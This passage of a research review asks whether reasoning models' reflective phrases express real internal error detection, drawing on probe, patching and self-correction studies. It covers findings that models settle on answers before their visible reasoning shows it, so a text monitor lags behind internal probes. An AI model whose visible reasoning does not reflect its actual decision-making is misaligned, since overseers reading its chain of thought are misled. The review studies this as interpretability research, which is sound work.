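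Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern in two open models from the company MiroMind. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

These results fit the imitation view well, but the count starts at the first answer, so better checking before that point could explain why first answers improved. First answers did not get longer as the training data included more reflections, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

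### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for moments when a model drops one approach and takes up another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning and sampled their responses every 50 steps. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained such a shift. The abstract gives the size of the study as over a million responses, and the separate runs add up to 1,043,200. The main statistical test uses 723,200 of them, all from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

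Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the full set. Responses with a shift were right 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the others. About 70% of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which only one model attempted and almost never solved, with or without a shift, so the overall gap is not very informative. The gap on mathematics is more informative. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of responses with a shift and 32.7% of those without one, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 28.2% and 66.1%. When the researchers adjusted for shifts being more common on some problems than others, the smaller model's gap shrank from about 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, responses with a shift were right more often than the rest, but the adjusted difference could have been due to chance.

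The remaining 8 points don't show that shifting does harm, because a model with a good error detector would also shift mostly when an attempt was going badly. A fair test would compare these attempts with equally bad ones in which the model carried on. Nyandwi and colleagues come closer to this. Among responses in which a judge model found a failure of reasoning, accuracy was 39 points higher for those with a self-correction. They also compared eight responses by Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics questions. In the reasoning version of the model, responses with a self-correction were about 27 points more accurate than other responses to the same question, while expressions of doubt made no difference. The judge could see the correct answer when it labelled each response, which may have inflated these figures, especially the first. Still, expressing doubt looks much more like a mannerism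 than self-correction does.

The study's data on uncertainty are better evidence for imitation. If internal doubt caused the shifts, they should be more common when a model's probabilities are spread over many possible next words. This was true on crosswords, but on mathematics the odds of a shift fell by about 42% for each standard deviation of extra uncertainty. However, average uncertainty over a whole response is a crude measure of doubt about a particular step, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that very uncertain responses may ramble without clearly changing approach.

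Reflection can be common even when shifts are rare. By d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's strict definition, DeepSeek-R1 shifted in only 0.4% to 0.6% of its responses to the 500 mathematics problems. The later version that Kang and colleagues tested gave more than six candidate answers per response on the same benchmark. Nearly all of its returns to an answer were presumably ordinary checks, which the strict definition excludes.

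### Repeating the same mistake

Mathematics gives a model a lot to check its answers against. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, the more open task of writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models could invent questions or adapt existing trick questions, but could not copy items from the test.

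Only 59 of 256 questions passed. The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed and asked it to explain why, write advice for itself, and try again using that advice. Of 567 retries that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same way as before. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads, writing incorrectly that it was not part of the test. On the retry, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification.

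The 85.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because a few kinds of failure were so common that retries failing at random would have matched the earlier failure 74.7% of the time. The figure also leaves out the retries that succeeded, and the average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. Better evidence for imitation is that a plain instruction to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, so much of the benefit apparently came from trying again. Only advice in the form of an explanation did better.

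The models didn't have to find their own mistakes in this experiment, so it measures only how well they repair them. The judges were also language models, and they agreed only moderately with human raters, so some of the repeated violations may be repeated errors by the judges.

### How many errors were there to correct?

A good checker should confirm right answers. On Math500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 95.2% of its first answers right and averaged 6.3 candidate answers per response, which makes 5.3 reflections. If it had corrected every wrong first answer and changed nothing else, corrections would still have made up less than 1% of its reflections. A correction rate below 2% is therefore compatible with perfect checking on that benchmark. The same rate would indicate imperfect checking by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2025, where the model got two thirds of its first answers wrong.

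Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, give a formula that separates the two abilities involved. They call the share of right answers that a model keeps its confidence level, CL, and the share of wrong answers that it repairs its critique score, CS. Then

accuracy after = accuracy before × CL + (1 − accuracy before) × CS

In a test of older models, each question was asked a second time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. A second look raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below CS / (1 − CL + CS), where CL is the share of right answers kept and CS is the share of wrong answers corrected. For these values, the threshold is about 88%. If both rates stay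 constant over repeated rounds, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, accuracy moves toward that threshold.

Kang and colleagues report the accuracy of first and final answers, which allows a partial version of this calculation. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net share of errors repaired. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it ranges from 7% to 19% across the eight models. On Math500 it is between 30% and 67%, and on AIME 2024 between −3% and 9%. Reflection after a first answer therefore repairs a good share of errors on easy problems and very few on hard ones. The low figures on AIME could mean that the models failed to notice their errors, or that they noticed but couldn't solve the problem.

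*FoE* found that later solutions corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions across five models on AIME 2025 and a set of hard science questions. More solutions went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Its result for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 conflicts with that of Kang and colleagues, who found a net gain of 2.9 points. *FoE* divides the text into complete solutions, while Kang and colleagues divide it into candidate answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

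The table below compares repairs with losses where the published figures allow it. Only limits are available for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen2.5-1.5B figures come from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers reran each question with a cue such as "Wait, something is not right".

| Model and task | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Change in accuracy (points) | Source |
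|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Math500, unprompted | at least 67% | at most 2.8% | +5.2 | Kang and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K, asked again | 44.9% | 8.3% | +7.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K, asked again | 23.9% | 3.2% | −1.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Math500, with a cue | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 | d'Aliberti and Ribeiro |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords, with a cue | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.5 | d'Aliberti and Ribeiro |

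A higher rate of change among wrong answers doesn't prove that a model can tell them from right ones. A model that ignores its first answer and solves each problem again with the same skill can produce the same pattern. On any given question, it is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so about equal numbers of answers change each way and accuracy stays about the same. If 90 of its 100 first answers are right and 4 answers change each way, it corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils only 4.4% of its right ones.

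The change in accuracy is a better guide. In the crossword results, 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse, which looks like a blind second try. GPT-4 Turbo fixed wrong answers at seven times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but it still did worse than a blind second try would have. The other three rows show a real gain.

The 67% for Qwen3-8B is uncertain because some of the repairs may be first answers that the marking model misread. Human raters rejected about 6% of the candidate answers they checked, and only 7.8% of the model's first answers on Math500 counted as wrong. Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on scoring first answers in this way. They made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Its error rate on Math500 was 5.6% when they stopped it and 2.6% when they let it continue, and over all five benchmarks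 the rates were 19.1% and 15.3%. Although reflection had seemed to do little in the counts, it prevented about a fifth of the model's errors overall and about half on Math500, the easiest benchmark.

A gain in accuracy from reflection is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection is only for show, but it doesn't establish that the model detects its errors. A model that solves a problem several times and picks the most common answer will also become more accurate, even if it checks right and wrong answers equally often. Imitated checking could therefore be useful, because a model that copies the habit of redoing a sum actually redoes it. To find out whether errors trigger checking, researchers have to compare how often it starts after wrong steps and after right ones, as Kou and colleagues did with OLMo-3.

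It is also unclear how far these findings extend to the strongest models. Nyandwi and colleagues compared Qwen models of increasing size on mathematics problems with images. At 2 billion parameters, reasoning responses with a self-correction were 30 percentage points more accurate than those without. At 32 billion, the difference was 5.9 points, although 61.3% of responses still contained one. Either the larger model corrected itself more out of habit, or it had fewer errors to fix. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier critical findings reflected a training quirk absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. Outsiders can't repeat Kang and colleagues' count on those models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought.

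## The case that reflection expresses a real internal evaluation

The opposing view is that phrases such as "wait, that is wrong" express a real internal evaluation. Google DeepMind's experiments on short factual answers provide the best evidence that such an evaluation exists and affects what models write next. Researchers at Harvard University and the AI company Goodfire have looked for something similar in long chains of thought.

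### Confidence before anyone asks for it

A model asked how sure it is of an answer could work out a rating on the spot from the question and answer, or it could retrieve an estimate it formed while finishing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They showed it a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

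Each hidden state in a language model can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The line break comes after the answer and before the request for a rating, so its hidden state can contain information about the question and the answer but can't be influenced by the request. If changing this hidden state changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to its confidence before the request.

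The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between 25 answers that Gemma had rated most confidently and 25 it had rated least confidently. All 50 answers were right, so the vector did not simply separate right from wrong. Adding the vector at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Adding or subtracting it at the next token had no effect.

They then used activation patching, first replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions so the model no longer had access to the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest level. Copying back the original hidden state at the line break, in one layer, restored 24.3% of the lost confidence, while copying back the next token's state restored none. The researchers attribute the partial recovery to the damage that remained everywhere else in the model, but confidence may also reach the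 rating by other routes.

A swap experiment suggests that the line break probably does more than carry a copy of the answer when it restores confidence. The researchers took the hidden state at the line break from one question and inserted it into a run on a different question. States from confident answers raised the confidence rating, and states from unconfident answers lowered it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between two equally confident answers. If the state held only the answer, it would not fit the new question, and confidence should have fallen or changed haphazardly.

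To help trace how information reaches the model's rating, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. When they stopped the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the rating, from attending directly to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they used a short prompt and stopped that token from attending to the line break, about 21% changed. The second result did not appear with the original prompt, probably because the information could also reach the last token through the hundred or more tokens in between.

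The stored estimate seems to be more than a record of how strongly the model favoured the words of its answer. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions just before the answer, where the model picks its first word, did not affect the rating. The model therefore seems to assess the finished answer in some way. This fits the second-order account of human confidence, but it also fits the account in which evidence keeps arriving after the decision, since the line break comes after the answer.

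Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. This test is the most relevant to reflection because the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. Patching and swaps at the line break worked again, but erasing the information there made no difference to the ratings. This is probably because information about confidence was also spread through the chain of thought, where it grew stronger towards the end. A reasoning model can evidently carry such information while it reasons, but the study did not examine whether this information predicted when Magistral reconsidered a step.

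The signal affects behaviour as well as ratings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a third paper from the same group, found that steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. This large causal effect does not show that the signal is accurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the circuit that writes stated confidence depends on which answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is right.

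### Verifying and correcting an answer

The next experiment tested whether the same stored signal helps a model find its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions briefly, without reasoning, and rate its confidence. They then showed it each question with its answer and asked for a Y or N verdict on whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it the verdict too and asked it to answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

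Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a d' of 1.67, somewhat better than the 1.29 that OLMo-3 achieved on planted arithmetic errors after reinforcement learning, though the tasks are very different. Gemma's criterion is 1.34 if a "no" counts as flagging an error. (The paper counts a "yes" as the response, which reverses the sign.) OLMo-3's criterion was close to zero, so Gemma was far more reluctant to flag errors. The published figures imply that more than four fifths of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong.

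Gemma's verdict largely determined whether it revised an error. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. In both groups, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

To find out what predicts these outcomes, the researchers compared Gemma's token probabilities and stated confidence with a probe that read the hidden state at the line break. The table gives the AUROC for three predictions.

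| Predictor | Whether the first answer is right | Whether Gemma rejects a wrong answer | Whether a changed answer is right, if the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.481 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| Probe at the line break | not given | 0.958 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, token probabilities did not help predict which errors Gemma would catch. Stated confidence did much better, and the probe was nearly perfect (0.958), even though it read a hidden state from before Gemma was asked for a verdict. An appendix gives slightly different values for token probabilities (0.530) and stated confidence (0.703). The paper also reports 0.892 for the probe on wrong answers, in a plot of scores from a single probe trained on Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts. Both probe figures measure how well the probe predicts the verdict.

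Over all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Stated confidence was also better than token probabilities at predicting the verdict, but slightly worse at predicting correctness (AUROC 0.74 against 0.76). Gemma clearly has an internal evaluation of its answers that differs from its token probabilities, but the experiment doesn't show that this evaluation is more accurate.

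The probe only weakly predicted which errors Gemma could fix. Its AUROC of 0.614 was better than that of Gemma's outward signals, which performed at chance level, but a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, possibly on a different subset. The probe did better for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it reached 0.679, and when Gemma had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, where it reached 0.862.

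Patching again provided the causal evidence. On 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the hidden state at the line break raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring either of two later tokens recovered nothing, even though a probe could read the coming verdict from them. Erasing the line break's state alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. In a middle layer, erasing only that last token left d' at 0.82, and erasing both left it at 0.31. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, where restoring the line break recovered 70% of the loss.

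The researchers also tested Gemma on wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the obviously wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This gap may not mean that Gemma favours its own work, because its own errors are the wrong answers that its knowledge made seem most plausible, so they should be the hardest for it to recognise. The prompt also differed, describing each GPT-4o answer as "the candidate's answer".

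The 3.7-point gain in accuracy also warrants some caution. The first answers had to be brief, while the second often included reasoning, which may have helped by itself. GPT-4o graded both, and it agreed with exact matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones, so more lenient grading of longer answers could explain some of the gain. A fairer baseline would let Gemma answer again at length without giving a verdict first.

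### An opinion or an error detector

Studies of this kind can confuse a model's judgement of an answer with the answer's correctness. Right answers are usually the ones a model judges to be right, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones might learn to detect the model's judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on cases where the model misjudges its answer, either by endorsing a wrong one, such as saying that 14 × 14 is 197 and then confirming it, or by rejecting a right one. A probe should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones if it detects correctness, and lower if it detects the model's judgement.

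Lu tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including OLMo-3-7B, on mathematics and film trivia. For each model, Lu found the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight tests, wrong answers the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu then tried to isolate separate directions for correctness and belief. When applied to the other subject, the belief direction had AUROCs above 0.5 in every test (0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction's were all below 0.5 (0.167 to 0.441).

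These tests deliberately used unusual cases. Lu kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only confident verdicts. In ordinary use, belief and correctness agree much more often, and either kind of probe would find many errors. The method also relies only on simple average differences, so a more elaborate probe might find a separate signal for correctness.

Lu's result partly supports the view that reflection expresses an internal evaluation. A direction that works for both multi-step arithmetic and the names of actors looks like a general evaluation rather than a collection of cues about one subject. Kumaran and colleagues found similar transfer, but only one way. A probe trained on verdicts about pairs of sentences predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, while a probe trained on the trivia verdicts predicted the sentence-pair verdicts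 with an AUROC of only 0.587. If such an evaluation causes reflections, however, they will miss wrong answers that the model judges correct, which on trivia made up about two thirds of Gemma's errors.

### Confidence during long reasoning

None of this yet concerns a model that interrupts its own chain of thought. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science and usually takes several steps of reasoning. At each point in a chain of thought, they estimated which of the four options the model would finally choose, using three methods:

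- A probe predicted the final choice from the hidden states so far.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option at once, which they call forced answering.
- A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it pointed to, if any.

If the probe and forced answering can identify the model's choice well before the text monitor can, the model has settled on an answer without revealing it in its text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the choice well from the start, and the text monitor did so only later. On the science questions, no method predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice well at first, and all three then improved at similar rates. The researchers regard this as genuine reasoning.

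The gap between the probe and the monitor is the difference in how fast their accuracy rose, with zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so by this measure its reasoning on the hard science questions was still well short of fully genuine. Part of the gap may also come from the monitor's instructions to give no answer rather than guess too early.

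Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the contrast. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

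The researchers then counted turns in the reasoning, using Gemini to label each paragraph that reconsidered an earlier step, reported a sudden realisation or backtracked. They classed a chain of thought as highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On the recall questions, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains of thought and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this standard. The table gives the number of turns per paragraph.

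| Type of turn | DeepSeek-R1, highly confident | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All turns | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Both models turned about twice as often when they were less confident. If the turns were a mannerism unrelated to the question or to anything inside the model, the rates should have been about equal.

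### What a twofold difference can support

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* goes further, stating that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The counts don't support this. Combined with the overall rate for each model, they imply that about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's turns and 10% of GPT-OSS's came from highly confident chains of thought. Those shares are small partly because these chains of thought contained only about 28% and 16% of the paragraphs. The remaining responses did not all have large shifts in belief either, since they would include a response in which the probe's confidence rose steadily from 85% to 99%.

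Imitation could also produce a twofold difference. Models are less confident on harder questions, and the people or models that wrote the training text probably reconsidered more often on those questions. A model that learned to write "let me reconsider" when a question looks difficult would show the same pattern without relying on any internal signal of doubt. The OLMo-3 test avoids this problem because it compares matched flawed and clean solutions.

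The study also sorted responses by confidence rather than correctness. If a model was confidently wrong throughout a response, that response would count as highly confident, and the model's failure to reconsider would make its changes of course look more faithful. Sorting by confidence is reasonable for testing whether reflections express the model's internal state, but tracking errors is a stricter requirement. The researchers also told Gemini to label only genuine changes of course. It may have skipped many routine uses of "wait", so the rates could make reflective language in general look more selective than it is.

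The timing of the turns should help separate the explanations. An internal change should come before the reflection if it sets the reflection off, and after it if the model reconsiders out of habit and discovers something in the process. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer from one paragraph to the next, and checked whether turns occurred within 10 paragraphs of them.

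On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump as at other times, as the internal-evaluation view predicts. The link disappeared on the science questions, where the model's reasoning had seemed most genuine. For GPT-OSS, the main text reports that turns tended to come before jumps. According to an appendix, reconsiderations followed 59% of jumps on recall questions, compared with 35% of stretches without a jump, but the trend was reversed on science questions. The results depended heavily on the size of the jump and the length of the window, and the researchers concluded there was no simple relationship.

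This is a real weakness in the case, but the test is coarse. Ten paragraphs can contain several changes of direction, and a gradual loss of confidence would not register as a jump. A model might also doubt its leading answer, check it and keep it without the probe's reading moving by 20 points.

### Reflection without a request

Kumaran and colleagues connect the two bodies of work by proposing that reasoning models may have learned to consult the stored evaluation at intermediate points in a chain of thought and to backtrack when it is unfavourable. This would explain how reinforcement learning could make reflection more useful without creating a new ability to recognise errors.

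The Gemma experiments did not test the proposal. Gemma gave a verdict and a second answer because the prompt asked for each. The best reply to this objection is that the evaluation at the line break existed before either request, but a stored evaluation need not trigger anything by itself. The label "Your answer" might even lead a model to expect a judgement to follow. A result in the middle of a calculation usually has no such label and is often not a finished answer.

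*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that an evaluation of finished answers extends to unfinished ones. Theron had four open models solve mathematics problems and state, after every step, their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Across 2,017 flawed solutions, the models' average confidence in the first wrong step ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position, stated confidence separated sound from flawed reasoning with AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561, at best slightly better than guessing.

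The models did respond to doubt when Theron supplied it. Writing in a confidence of 10% rather than 95% at the wrong step raised the share of solutions they later corrected by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Doing the same at correct steps lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points, so the models reacted to the stated doubt whether or not it was justified.

Theron measured only the figures the models wrote down, and hidden states can contain more. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The four models (7 to 15 billion parameters) were also ordinary instruction-following models, without the training that makes reasoning models backtrack. The result is therefore more a reason not to assume that monitoring is continuous than a refutation of the proposal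 about reasoning models.

### Newer models

The largest model in either of Kumaran and colleagues' main studies has 27 billion parameters, and the stored evaluation may work differently in much larger models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) is a closer follow-up to *Reasoning Theater*. It tested Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. Some of these models are newer than DeepSeek-R1, but all are much smaller. The researchers cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer, to follow its leading answer from beginning to end.

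The model usually committed to its answer at a single sentence in its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Before that point, called the commitment boundary, the model often favoured an answer that it later abandoned, and gave that answer an average probability of 0.69. It abandoned largely the same answers across several chains of thought sampled for the same mathematics problem. These answers look like real hypotheses that the model considered and rejected, and they are the study's clearest sign that some revisions are genuine.

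After the boundary, the models continued to hedge and recheck but rarely changed their answers. Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its chain of thought, compared with 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasised difficulty. The new study may understate how much reasoning is redundant, because it left out questions that models could answer correctly without reasoning.

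The researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the earlier text intact and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. Keeping the answer was easier in the second condition because the model could still read the original solution. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model evidently still took some account of its later checks, so a check that confirmed the answer might have changed it if the result had been different.

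## The case that models hold an error signal but seldom act on it

The third view is that models hold an error signal, but that it is only loosely connected to the mechanism that makes them write "wait". Gemma's stored evaluation doesn't count against this view, because Gemma gave its verdicts on request and the view concerns unprompted reflection. *Reasoning Theater* gives the view some support, since DeepSeek-R1 kept going through the options after a probe could already read its final choice. But the probe detected which answer the model would give, not whether that answer was right.

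### A probe for right and wrong answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about correctness in six open reasoning models. DeepSeek made five of them by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's chains of thought. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers divided each chain of thought into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and marked it right or wrong. Chunks without an answer were merged with the nearest chunk that had one. In the invented example about multiples of 3 and 5, the first chunk would end at 26 and be labeled "wrong", and the second would run from "Wait" to 23 and be labeled "right". The researchers then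 trained a probe to predict the label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. In many cases the best probe was linear, meaning it needed only a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

The paper reports an AUROC above 0.7 for probes tested on the kind of problem used to train them, but its table gives 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Probes on the same model scored 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems, and those on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored over 0.9 on AIME. The paper also describes the calibration error as below 0.1, which is true of most values in the table, but the error reaches 0.13 for the same Qwen model on AIME and 0.14 for the smallest model.

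Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics datasets but poorly from mathematics to logic. In the 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on mathematics had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic puzzles. Those in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better, at 0.72 and 0.73. The size of their drop from mathematics to logic is unclear, because the tables for the other models appear to repeat the 8-billion-parameter model's scores as their baseline.

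To test whether the models used this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems once the probe's estimated probability that an answer was correct reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. The researchers conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information.

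The saving shows that the model often carried on when it could safely have stopped. But a model might waste tokens confirming its right answers and still be good at reconsidering its wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers cut the text at words like "wait". Every answer except the last therefore has such a word after it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

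### Correctness or difficulty

The probe may have been detecting something other than correctness, such as problem difficulty. Suppose a model gives four right answers to each of ten easy problems and four wrong answers to each of ten hard ones. A probe that detected only difficulty would have an AUROC of 1, but it could not detect an error on an easy problem.

This is a serious concern for the best result, an AUROC of over 0.9 on AIME, which is based on 104 answers to 25 problems after the researchers discarded those the model did not finish. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, later ran the same model on the 2026 AIME problems. In 97 of 113 responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, sometimes repeatedly, so the answers within each of those responses were either all right or all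 wrong. If the model behaved similarly on the 2025 problems, most of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different problems, and a probe for difficulty could have done well on them.

Using the probe to decide when to stop the model gave up to 5 points more accuracy than stopping after a fixed number of answers. This doesn't establish that the probe detects errors, because a probe for difficulty would also beat a fixed number by stopping early on easy problems and letting the model continue on hard ones.

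In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from partway through a chunk, before the model had written its answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at its peak. The early accuracy must come from the problem or the chosen approach, since there was no answer yet to evaluate. The rise near the end suggests that the hidden state also contains information about the answer itself. However, about three quarters of the model's answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have been about 75% accurate, which makes all these figures less impressive.

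Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that the probe may partly detect answers the model has memorised, because the MATH problems were public before the models were trained. They also object that Zhang and colleagues never altered the signal to test its effect.

A cleaner test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Lu did this with ordinary question answering and found that a simple direction for correctness mostly tracked the model's own judgement. In long reasoning, a probe probably detects a mixture of difficulty, the model's belief and some information about the answer. That mixture is useful for deciding when to stop, but it supports the third view less strongly than an AUROC of 0.9 suggests.

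### Comparing digits instead of checking the sum

A clearer case of unused information comes from much smaller models and much easier problems. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gave four models word problems with worked solutions and had them complete a sentence about whether each solution was valid. Every problem involved adding two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit total. All four models could do these sums themselves without error.

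Suppose Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. One flawed solution reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Another reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Someone who redid the sum would reject both. The models usually rejected the first and accepted the second. The table shows how often they correctly classified both a flawed solution and its error-free counterpart.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the answer |
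|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The researchers traced the difference to a few attention heads, the components through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Some heads in the middle layers respond strongly when the digits of the total match those of the final answer. In the first solution, only the first digits of 16 and 13 match. In the second, both digits match, as they would in a correct solution. When the researchers patched six of these heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B to behave as they do when the two numbers differ, the model became much better at catching the second kind of error.

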